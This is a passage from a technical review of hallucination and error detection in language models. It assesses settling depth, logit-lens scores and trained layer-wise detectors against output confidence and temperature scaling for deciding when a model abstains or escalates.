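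This favours the confusion score but doesn't show that the score ranks answers better, because the two cut-offs may let through different shares of right answers. Confidence can't exceed 1, so with an average of 0.93, probably well over half of the right answers scored above the average. If the average confusion score splits the right answers more evenly, using it as the cut-off would catch more errors partly by withholding more right answers. An AUROC for each score would have avoided the problem.

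The score also misses uncertainty that persists from the internal classifier to the final output. If an internal classifier gives three labels a third each and the final probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the distance is only 0.13, even though the final prediction is still uncertain. If the final probabilities are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the distance is 1.13. Confusion measures how far the prediction moved, so it works best alongside a measure of how uncertain the final prediction is.

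### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, which can be measured without training any extra classifiers. At each layer, they take the network's vector for an image, find the 30 training images with the nearest vectors at that layer, and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the label is "cat" on the raw image, "dog" after layer 1 and "cat" after every later layer, and the final answer is "cat", the prediction depth is 2.

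One study trained 250 copies of the ResNet18 network on each of four image datasets, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images. On the held-out images, answers with a low prediction depth were right more often. Depth was also similar across copies and, to a lesser extent, across different kinds of network, so it depends a good deal on the image, not just on the training run.

In a further test, the depth at which an answer settled in one network predicted how much 24 other networks agreed with one another. When an answer settled early, the others nearly always agreed on a label, but the shared label was sometimes wrong. This is the worst kind of error for abstention, because early settling makes the answer look safe and a second network trained on the same data would probably give the same wrong label.

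Baldock and colleagues also found that answers with a low depth had a wider margin between the top label and the other labels in the final output. Depth and final confidence therefore carry some of the same information.

### Right and wrong answers in five language models

Kim, Yoo and Oh studied the same question in language models. They used the tuned lens on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: two versions of Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The multiple-choice questions came from 11 families of datasets covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and logic. Some families have several versions, for example with and without a supporting passage, so there are 17 datasets and 85 pairs of model and dataset, each with about 1,100 to 14,000 answers. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered with a single option letter.

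For each question, Kim, Yoo and Oh tracked the probability of the model's final top-ranked option through the layers. They then averaged these curves separately for right and wrong answers. In each of the five models, both averages stayed low for many layers and then rose abruptly at the same layers. After the rise, the curve for wrong answers stayed somewhat lower. Histograms of prediction depth also peaked at the same layers for both groups. They conclude that the models commit to an answer at certain layers, largely regardless of whether it is right.

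The average curves can't reveal overthinking, however, because they track only the option that eventually wins and combine all the others into one line. If the right option led at layer 18 and lost at layer 25, the curves wouldn't show its temporary lead. Such reversals do happen in language models. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the accuracy of the layer readings peaked partway through the model and then fell when the prompt contained misleading examples.

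The correlations between being wrong and committing later don't quite match the curves. Wrong answers do tend to settle later, but the tendency is weak and can reverse. In the table of results, 81 of the 85 correlations are positive, and they range from −0.17 to 0.48 with a median of about 0.25. The paper's text reports that 97% are positive and 80% are below 0.3, but the values in the table work out at 95% and 68%. Three of the four negative correlations come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

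The strength of the correlation varies a lot between models, even on one dataset. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, it was 0.48 for Llama-3-8B and for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 0.10 for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. A developer could not assume that a depth threshold chosen for one model would work on another.

Kim, Yoo and Oh also looked at whether the gap in depth between wrong and right answers grows with competence. They measured competence on each dataset by Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. In three models the gap was larger on datasets with a higher kappa, though in one the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The two larger models had no significant trend. The researchers suggest that more competent models may learn to adapt their use of layers to uncertainty.

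Lucky guesses could produce the same trend. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the four-option questions in one dataset and guesses the rest. It gets 40% right, and half of its right answers are guesses, which presumably settle as late as its wrong ones. If it knows 80% of the answers in another dataset, it gets 85% right, and only about 6% of its right answers are guesses. Even if the true gap in depth between known and guessed answers were the same on both datasets, the measured gap between right and wrong answers would be 50% of the true gap on the first dataset and 94% on the second.

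### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation is hard to read as a measure of triage. If the depths of right and wrong answers both follow a normal distribution with equal spread, and a share p of the answers is wrong, then a correlation r corresponds to a gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, of

d = r / √(p(1 − p)(1 − r²)),

and the AUROC is the standard normal probability of falling below d/√2. With 30% errors and r = 0.3, d is 0.69 and the AUROC is also about 0.69. Real depths are whole numbers of layers and tend to bunch together, so this is only a rough guide.

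Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, would get 300 of them wrong, and escalates the 200 answers that settled last:

| Correlation | AUROC | Errors among the 200 escalated | Selective risk on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (lowest in the study) | 0.40 | 40 | 32% |
| 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.25 (median) | 0.65 | 95 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 103 | 25% |
| 0.48 (highest) | 0.80 | 136 | 21% |
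| Perfect ranking | 1.00 | 200 | 12.5% |

At the median, escalating a fifth of the questions would cut the error rate by only about four percentage points. That could still be worthwhile if escalation takes few resources, but prediction depth alone isn't reliable enough where errors have serious consequences.

### A score that needs the answer key

Rathi (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo. Rathi used the logit lens on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and scored each next-word prediction by three features of its path through the layers. These scores had an AUROC of 0.815 on 32,453 tokens, compared with 0.778 for the softmax probability.

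But the features describe the rank of the correct next token at each layer. The share of layers at which the correct token is among the top ten had most of the weight in the score. A deployed system doesn't know the correct token, so it couldn't compute the score. Rathi also fitted the weights on the full corpus, leaving no separate data for evaluation.

Given this advantage, the margin over softmax is small. Among predictions with a softmax probability between 0.4 and 0.6, where a second signal would help most, softmax did much better (0.837 against 0.601). Tokens whose rank improved only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong 86% of the time. Rathi argues that softmax can't detect these tokens, but their average softmax probability was 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens whose rank improved smoothly and early, so low output confidence already identified many of them.

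### Late settling in long reasoning

In models that write out their reasoning, late settling can be associated with better answers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) classed a token as "deep-thinking" if its layer readings came close to the final distribution only in about the last 15% of layers. They computed the share of these tokens in each response. They tested eight configurations of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate science questions, with 25 responses to each question.

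A higher share was associated with higher accuracy in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of output confidence. In one of the two exceptions, Qwen3-30B on the 2024 mathematics problems, the correlation was −0.657.

These correlations are not comparable with those of Kim, Yoo and Oh. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five equal groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, then correlated each group's average share with its accuracy. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual answers. If the groups' average shares were evenly spaced and their accuracies were 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, the correlation would be 1, but the AUROC for individual answers would be about 0.52.

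The direction of the result still matters, because a rule that treated late convergence as a warning sign in every setting would probably withhold some of a reasoning model's best responses. In an example response, connecting words and stock phrases settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. A high share of late tokens may therefore mean that a response contains more calculation and less filler, which is different from a single option letter settling late.

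Chen and colleagues used the measure to choose among responses to the same question. They had the model generate the first 50 tokens of 48 responses, finished only the half that scored highest on the measure, and took a majority vote among those. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 mathematics problems, this gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the computation. They didn't test whether the measure can identify questions the model should hand to someone else.

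### How much a passage helps at each layer

Some questions come with a passage that may not contain the answer. For these, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, measure how much the passage helps the model predict the words of the question. At each layer ℓ they read the model's token probabilities with the logit lens and compute

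I_ℓ = H_ℓ(Q | no passage) − H_ℓ(Q | passage),

where H_ℓ is the average of −log₂ p over the question's tokens, and p is the probability that layer ℓ gives to each token after the ones before it. The layerwise usable information is the sum of I_ℓ over all layers. If the question's tokens cost 6.0 bits each at one layer without the passage and 5.2 with it, that layer adds 0.8. If another layer goes from 7.0 to 7.3, it subtracts 0.3.

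The formula does not use the model's answer, so a system can compute the score before answering. The extra pass over just the question adds only 1% to 16% overhead to a normal pass. But the score is the same whatever the model answers, so it can only indicate whether the question suits the passage.

In a paper from the 2025 EMNLP conference, the researchers first varied the instructions. On QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a text, scores averaged between −4 and −5 with no instruction, between −0.5 and 0 with an open-ended instruction, and slightly above 0 when the prompt asked whether the question was answerable. When measured at the final layer alone, scores showed no consistent order across these prompts. The researchers interpret these results as sensitivity to ambiguous prompts.

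Other results fit that interpretation less well. In a test with 100 examples, "Always answer YES" scored 0.329 on answerable questions, slightly above the 0.322 for asking whether the question was answerable. "Did your family like cappuccino?" scored 0.180, the same as "Can you give the correct answer?". The score may partly reflect how predictable the wording of each prompt is. Scores differ so much between prompts that a threshold chosen for one would not work for another.

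Kim, Lamb and colleagues report that their sum over all layers distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions with higher AUROCs than several measures of output confidence. They tested it on three datasets, each with equal numbers of both kinds of question. They argue that summing over all layers matters because single layers are unstable. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the full sum classified 74.8% of cases correctly, compared with 51.8% for a method that reads only the last layer. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, the two methods were almost equal, at 55.9% and 55.2%.

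In the 100-example test, how well the average score separated answerable from unanswerable questions depended on the prompt. With a prompt about whether the question was answerable, answerable questions averaged 0.322 and unanswerable ones 0.321. With "Do you like your answer?", the averages were 0.161 and −0.023. With "Are you certain about the answer?", the score followed correctness instead, with right answers averaging 0.47, justified refusals 0.51, and wrong answers between −0.06 and 0.02. Each group had so few examples that these figures at best justify a larger test.

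### The path of the hidden vectors

Another approach doesn't use the vocabulary. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average the vectors of all the answer's tokens after each layer and treat the averages as points on a path. They measure the distance and the angle between each average vector and the next. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correct answers had longer paths relative to the straight-line distance from start to finish, but smaller angles between consecutive vectors.

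They combine the two features in two ways. One, CoE-R, divides each step's distance and angle by the overall distance and angle from the first vector to the last, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and averages over the steps. The other, CoE-C, is

CoE-C = (1/L) · |Σ M · e^(iA)|,

where L is the number of steps. Each step becomes an arrow in a plane, with length M and direction A, and the score is the length of the sum of the arrows divided by L. In both cases a higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be right.

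Across seven models, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics and about 0.64 on reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. CoE-R did about as well in most cases, but its AUROC on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B was 0.38, worse than guessing, while CoE-C reached 0.77 on the same answers.

Adding up the steps discards their order. For example, suppose the vectors in two paths all point the same way, so every angle is zero. If their lengths are 2, 3, 4 and 10 in the first path and 2, 8, 9 and 10 in the second, the steps are 1, 1 and 6 in the first and 6, 1 and 1 in the second. The largest step comes last in one path and first in the other, but CoE-C is 8/3 for both. More generally, any path gets the same score as its reverse, since distances and angles are the same in both directions. Chain-of-embedding therefore can't be used to test whether wrong answers settle later, even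 when it predicts errors well.

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports pairs of right and wrong answers with identical CoE-C scores but visibly different paths. It also reports that the direction of the effect changes between models. On SciQ, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.65 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.32 with Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the score for Llama-3.1-8B would give a useful AUROC of 0.68, but you need labelled answers to know that it should be reversed.

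### What overlapping averages can hide

Right and wrong answers can settle at the same average depth and still be easy to tell apart by depth. Suppose all right answers settle at layer 20, while half of the wrong ones settle at layer 14, because of common misconceptions, and the other half at layer 26, because the questions are hard. The average depth is 20 for both groups, and the correlation between depth and error is zero. But a rule that escalates any answer settling far from layer 20 would catch every error. Real data won't separate this cleanly, but Baldock and colleagues found confidently wrong early answers, which suggests that the pattern is plausible.

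Combining weak signals can also improve the AUROC. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, two independent signals that each have an AUROC of 0.69 have a combined AUROC of about 0.75, and four have about 0.83. Readings from neighbouring layers are far from independent, so combining them is likely to help less. In Srey and colleagues' data, the distance and angle features of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, but a simple logistic regression fitted to the two features with correctness labels still had a consistently higher AUROC than the fixed formula. Trained detectors extend this idea to many more features.

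*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that logit-lens readings are correlational, not causal. A signal can identify errors without causing them, so this matters little for triage on familiar inputs. It matters more when the inputs change, because the correlation between the signal and errors may no longer hold.

The comparisons also don't show how much information settling depth adds beyond the answer's final probability. In Kim, Yoo and Oh's study, wrong answers settled slightly later but also ended with a lower probability, and the correlations with depth don't control for that final probability.

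## Experiments with detectors trained on layer patterns

A trained detector learns from labelled answers which combination of layer readings best separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas most observational studies use fixed scores. Most of the detectors published in 2026 have average AUROCs between about 0.75 and 0.9, compared with about 0.65 for the median correlation between settling depth and error in Kim, Yoo and Oh's study. Combining layers explains part of that gap, and the choice of questions and answers probably explains another large part.

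### How researchers fit a detector

Researchers collect several hundred or several thousand answers, mark each one right or wrong, and record a list of numbers, called features, from the model's layers. They then fit a classifier to most of the examples, often 80%, and measure its AUROC on the rest. The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

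where the f's are the features. The fitting procedure chooses the constant b and the weights w that give the true labels of the training examples the highest probability. Suppose the features are the entropies at layers 10 and 20, and the fit gives b = −2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5. An answer with entropies of 2.0 and 0.4 has z = −0.4 and an estimated 40% chance of being wrong. If the entropy at layer 20 were 1.6, z would be 1.4 and the estimate 80%.

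Weights can be negative, so the detector can also use layers where low entropy is associated with errors. This avoids the problem with fixed formulas such as CoE-R, whose relationship to correctness changes direction from one model to another. A small neural network or a set of decision trees can also use combinations of layers, for example treating low entropy at an early layer as a sign of error only if the entropy rises again later.

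A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a classifier with that many inputs is flexible enough to easily fit accidental patterns in a few hundred examples. Much of the recent work therefore tries to summarize the layers in fewer numbers before fitting a classifier.

### Entropy at three points in every layer

TriLens, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses three entropies per layer, which makes 84 features for a 28-layer model and 126 for a 42-layer one. It reads the attention and feed-forward updates separately because attention mostly brings in information from the text, while the feed-forward part adds facts the model learned in training. If the two updates favour different words, their sum in the residual stream may hide the conflict.

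The researchers tested TriLens on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and four question-answering benchmarks, each with about 10,000 examples, half with wrong answers. TriLens's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it beat the ICR Probe, an earlier detector that records one number per layer about the update to the residual stream. The average gain was 0.121. The smallest, about 0.04, was for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's raw vectors, scored 0.830 to TriLens's 0.810.

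Yang and colleagues also report results with fewer features. Averaged over the 12 combinations, they are:

| Features | Classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best single layer | None | 0.755 |
| Residual stream, all layers | Logistic regression | 0.814 |
| All three readings, all layers | Logistic regression | 0.878 |
| Residual stream, all layers | Neural network | 0.868 |
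| Residual stream and feed-forward | Neural network | 0.893 |
| Residual stream and attention | Neural network | 0.897 |
| All three readings, all layers | Neural network | 0.909 |

With logistic regression, using all layers instead of only the best one raised the score by about 6 points, and including the attention and feed-forward readings raised it by another 6. Copying the residual-stream entropies three times, to match the number of inputs, added nothing. The readings still overlap a great deal. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, three independent signals, each as good as the best single layer, would be enough to reach 0.878, whereas TriLens uses around a hundred.

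The neural network's advantage is less certain. In a separate set of control runs, a network with all three readings averaged 0.869, slightly below logistic regression, so several points of its score seem to depend on training details.

They also trained a detector on the distance between each layer's reading and the final distribution. These distances capture late settling much as prediction depth does, but they keep the whole curve. The detector's AUROC was 0.76 on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs right answers with invented wrong ones, and between 0.85 and 0.89 on the other three benchmarks. Adding the distances to TriLens changed its average AUROC by less than 0.001. On these answers, the convergence curve contained much more information about errors than a single settling depth usually does, but TriLens's entropies already captured nearly all of it.

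TriLens also transferred fairly well between benchmarks. When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, it had a mean AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.738 for the ICR Probe and 0.678 for SAPLMA. Training and testing on the same benchmark gave 0.907. The four benchmarks are all English question answering with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a deployed system might face larger changes than those tested here.

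### Divergence between every pair of layers

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare the layers with one another and never read out a provisional answer. They take the vector after each layer, usually at a token that carries the answer, and apply a softmax to the vector's own coordinates. The result is a distribution over positions in the vector, not over words. For layers i and j they then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

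D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) = Σₖ pᵢ(k) · ln(pᵢ(k) / pⱼ(k)),

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For example, the divergence of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.085. In the other direction it is 0.092, so each pair of layers gets two entries. A 32-layer model produces a map of 32 × 32, or 1,024, numbers, a quarter of the length of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors. A set of decision trees learns to predict from this map whether the answer is right.

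The researchers used the models' own answers on tasks that included trivia, film reviews, school mathematics and working out what a pronoun refers to. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and AUPRC averages it over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the errors. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common errors are. Flagging answers at random gives an AUPRC equal to the error rate. The table gives the difference in AUPRC points between the layer maps and a linear classifier on raw activations.

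| Model | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Trained on one dataset, tested on another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −1.7 | +1.4 |

So the maps lose a little information that helps on familiar data, and some of it seems to be specific to the dataset. But a lead of one to three points is small compared with how far either kind of detector's score can fall when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, the map detector for Mistral scored 72.8 when trained on HotpotQA, 63.8 when trained on TriviaQA, 59.2 when trained on film reviews and 53.8 when trained on questions about films. Training on the test dataset didn't always give the best score, however. On TriviaQA, the detector trained on film reviews scored 71.2 and the one trained on TriviaQA only 55.0.

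Badash and colleagues also examined quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They trained detectors on the full-precision version of Qwen3-14B and tested them on a 4-bit version. The layer maps averaged an AUPRC of 0.820 over five datasets, and the raw-activation classifier averaged 0.800. The maps scored higher on three datasets and slightly lower on the other two. Most of the gain came from mathematics and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

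The detectors could therefore still rank answers after quantization, but their probabilities were no longer accurate. The researchers score each detector as 1 minus the average squared error of its probabilities, so higher is better. The average score was 0.37 for the maps and 0.32 for the raw activations. Giving every answer a 50% chance of being right would score 0.75. Anyone who quantizes a model after fitting a detector would have to choose the threshold again on new labelled answers.

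### One layer or all of them

Many detectors read a single layer, and someone has to choose it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, examined how much that choice costs. At each layer they train logistic regressions on the outputs of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part, and keep the head that does best on the training data. This gives one score z per layer. The detector then takes the plain average of these scores:

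HalluTracer score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L) / L.

It reads the last token of the prompt, so a system can compute the score before writing any answer.

Across 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks, the average had a mean AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.875 for the layer that did best on the training data. The average was better in all 18 cases, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. The choice of layer was also unstable. On one benchmark, the best layer for Qwen2.5-7B was different in each of five rounds of training on different parts of the same data.

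Guo, Wu and colleagues weighted the layers using Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that finds the weights that best separate the two groups, given how the layers' scores vary together. This gave a mean AUROC of 0.896, no better than equal weights. They found that the differences between layers carry information about truth, but most of it is already in the average. The weights also take a lot of data to fit, because a 64-layer model has 2,080 variances and covariances to estimate. With a sixteenth of the training data, the fitted weights did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 9.2 points.

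Averaging works here because each layer's score comes from a classifier trained so that a higher score means the same thing at every layer. Averaging raw entropies would be riskier. In TriLens, for example, replacing the three entropies at each layer with their mean lost most of the benefit of using them separately.

A developer who still wants to use a single layer can try the method in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported answer. The method estimates each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors for different answers vary. To do this, it compares the distance from each answer's vector to its nearest neighbor with the distance to its second nearest. The two distances tend to be almost equal when there are many dimensions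 and to differ more when there are few. The intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the middle layers and again near the end. The method picks the layer at the first peak that isn't followed by a continued rise.

Picking the layer this way requires no labels, but training the detector does. On the models' own answers to five sets of questions, the detector's average AUROC was 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Training a detector at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data gave 0.725 and 0.846. The new rule had a larger advantage on summaries, where it scored 0.608 and 0.771 against 0.591 and 0.712. A rule based on the consistency of training gradients did much worse, averaging 0.603 on the Llama model's answers to the questions.

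The best layer also depends on which signal the detector uses. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that classifiers of raw vectors worked best in the middle of the network. Yang and colleagues found that residual-stream entropy worked best at layer 1 or 2 of Gemma-2-9B on two benchmarks and near the end on the other two. A layer that works for one kind of signal, model or task is therefore a poor default for another.

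The choice of token matters too. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, and in one case it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". Reading the vector at the end of the first sentence, rather than at the last token, improved every method that Wang, Cao and colleagues tested.

### Dispersion across layers, token by token

Srey and colleagues replaced the fixed path formulas of the chain-of-embedding method with a detector called SIVR. For each token in an answer it computes three numbers. One is the entropy of the final output, and the other two describe how widely the token's vectors spread across the layers. Circular variance measures the spread of their directions:

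circular variance = 1 − ‖(u₀ + u₁ + … + u_L) / (L + 1)‖,

where u is a layer's vector rescaled to length 1 and the double bars stand for the length of the average. If all the vectors point the same way, the value is 0. For two vectors at right angles it is 0.29. The remaining number, the logarithm of the determinant of the vectors' covariance matrix, measures the volume over which they spread. A small transformer then reads these numbers token by token, together with a compressed version of the hidden vectors, so it can react to a sudden jump at a single wrong name.

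The two measures of spread, like the chain-of-embedding scores, can't show whether a change came early or late in the network, so SIVR's results aren't evidence that wrong answers settle late.

On the models' own answers, SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795 over three models, compared with 0.764 for the best of the other detectors. In an ablation on one of the three, Ministral-8B, the AUROC was 0.713 with only the two measures of spread, 0.763 with output entropy added, and 0.781 with the full detector. With the hidden vectors alone, it was 0.755.

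When the training questions came from a different dataset, the AUROC with hidden vectors alone fell by an average of 22 points to 0.494, no better than guessing. It fell by 12 points to 0.606 with only the three numbers per token, and by 15 points to 0.587 with the full detector. Adding the vectors therefore helped when the training and test questions came from the same dataset but hurt when they didn't. TriLens did much better in its own cross-dataset test, with an AUROC of 0.848, but SIVR's datasets differed more, ranging from trivia to medicine and mathematics, and its models had written the answers themselves.

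Collecting new labels for each task may not be a large burden, because Srey and colleagues got satisfactory results with as few as 128 labelled examples. The quality of the labels also matters. Srey and colleagues marked some free-text answers by word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this kind of marking with the judgments of a language model acting as judge. With a Llama model on one set of web questions, the Eigenscore detector had an AUROC of 0.813 under word overlap and 0.744 under the judge's labels. Answer length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 over three datasets under the judge's labels, so any detector trained on free text may be partly measuring length.

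### Answers the model did not write

TriLens extracts its features by running the model once over a question and an existing answer. HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 already included labels for right and wrong answers, while Yang and colleagues constructed the HotpotQA and TriviaQA examples with a fixed procedure. An abstaining system instead has to catch errors that the model itself makes.

Yang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that the feed-forward layers recall the true answer while the text contains the wrong one. For example, if a model has stored the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the supplied answer is "Sydney", the fact competes with the text, and the layer readings may stay spread out. A model that answers "Sydney" because it has stored Sydney as the capital may show no such conflict. If this explanation is right, the detector should do best on errors the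 model would not have made itself.

Supplied answers can also differ in wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. They also scored the answers by the similarity of the words in the right and wrong versions, without running a language model. On HaluEval this text score had an AUROC of 0.98. They argue that detectors with similar results on such data may only be picking up differences in phrasing. The six baselines for TriLens all use the model's probabilities or internal states, so they don't measure how well the text alone would do. TriLens's good transfer doesn't rule out the problem, because wrong answers in several benchmarks could share a length or style that distinguishes them from right ones.

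Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that most methods did little better than guessing on two datasets without answers in the prompt. The exceptions were two classifiers trained on hidden vectors, which reached 0.91 on HaluBench. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents.

Other studies suggest caveats to both results. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier given only the text of HaluBench's answers had an AUROC of 0.84, and they filtered the data before using it. The 0.91 may therefore depend a lot on the answers' wording. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an average of 0.857 on RAGTruth for a classifier trained on hidden vectors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth examples, and some of their detectors had nearly 50,000 features, so too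 little training data may explain the failure better than a missing signal does.

*Grounding Probes* used one model to read answers written by six others. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on text from the model they read. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but that the size of the reading model mattered more than whether it had written them. Much of what these detectors pick up therefore reflects how the reading model evaluates a text, rather than how uncertain the writing model was. That could still be useful for abstention, and a larger model could do the reading, but it is weak evidence of how the answer was formed.

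Test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers overstate the share of flagged answers that will be wrong when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. In a balanced set, 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model errs on only one question in ten, the share falls to 47%, and more than half of escalations are unnecessary. AUROC is the same in both cases. Pooling answers from different models can also distort AUROC. In *Grounding Probes*, the six models' error rates ranged from 9% to 56%, and pooling their answers raised AUROC from 0.896 to 0.924, because a detector scores higher if it recognizes answers from the less reliable models.

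### Why trained detectors do better than settling depth

The best tested explanation is that many weak signals add up. The TriLens ablation keeps the models, questions and answers fixed and changes only the features, and AUROC rises from 0.755 to 0.878 with a simple classifier. HalluTracer's comparison does the same and shows a smaller gain. Neither comparison removes the advantage of easy test answers, since every row of the TriLens table uses the same supplied answers. Even the best single layer in that table did better than a typical correlation with settling depth.

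Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, report a more extreme case on models' own answers, without fitting weights to labels. For each token, they measure how similar each layer's vector is to the final layer's. They find the layer where this similarity curve bends most sharply, score how steady the curve is before the bend and how fast it rises afterwards, and add the two scores. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversational questions, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.474, and their sum had an AUROC of 0.767. If both scores followed normal distributions, the sum could do this well only if their noise almost exactly cancelled out. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

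A detector may also use properties that don't show up in averages. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tracked attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the text, throughout each answer. Right and wrong answers differed more in how much this entropy fluctuated than in its average level. Comparing average curves, as Kim, Yoo and Oh did, would largely miss this difference.

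The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the combination of signals. Averaged over the three models, SIVR's AUROC was about 0.64 on three multiple-choice datasets and 0.84 on four free-text datasets of trivia, science and mathematics. On MMLU, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Kim, Yoo and Oh also used multiple-choice questions. On this type of task, SIVR, a trained detector with many features, did no better than settling depth did at its median correlation.

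Lucky guesses explain some of this. If a model knows 40% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, even a detector that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would have an AUROC of only 0.86. The datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and marking, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. The pattern can vary even within one kind of task. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) applied the logit lens to yes-or-no decisions about clinical records. For some decisions, the model's preference grew more slowly through the layers when it was wrong. For others, the curves for right and wrong answers were indistinguishable.

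Researchers have tested the effect of the answer source least directly. HalluTracer's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.99 when it judged supplied statements and between 0.71 and 0.81 when it predicted errors in the models' own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This gap is consistent with supplied answers being easier to judge, but the questions also differed. *HACK* (2025), which comes closer to a controlled test, reports that a detector trained on data specific to a model was better at finding that model's hallucinations than one trained on non-specific data.

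No one has yet fitted the same detector separately to a model's own wrong answers and to supplied wrong answers of similar length, using the same questions for both. Until someone does, a developer who wants to know how many of a model's errors a detector would catch should test it on answers the model wrote.

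## Head-to-head comparisons with output confidence

Anyone who can read a model's intermediate layers can also read the output probabilities that come with every answer, so an internal signal is useful for abstention only if it catches errors that the output misses. Most comparisons use the raw maximum softmax probability as the baseline, but developers can improve on it without using the layers. They can rescale the probabilities, compare several sampled answers, or train a detector on the output alone.

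### Temperature scaling

Language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning can damage this calibration. The usual repair is temperature scaling. For logits z and a fitted constant T, it computes

p = softmax(z / T).

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. Developers usually choose the temperature that maximizes the probability of the correct answers in a labelled set.

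Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, with logits of 4 and 0 on the first and 2 and 0 on the second. Its confidence is 0.98 on the first and 0.88 on the second. Temperature scaling with T = 4 lowers these to 0.73 and 0.62. The option with the higher logit stays ahead, so the answers don't change, as *SupportCal* (2026) points out. The questions also keep their order by confidence, because with two options confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, and T shrinks every gap by the same factor. The AURC therefore stays the same.

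With more than two options, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. At T = 1, logits of (10, 9, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.73, and logits of (2.2, 0, 0, 0) give 0.75. At T = 2, the top probabilities are 0.62 and 0.50, because a higher temperature adds more to the combined probability of three weak alternatives than to that of one strong alternative. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that such swaps are rare.

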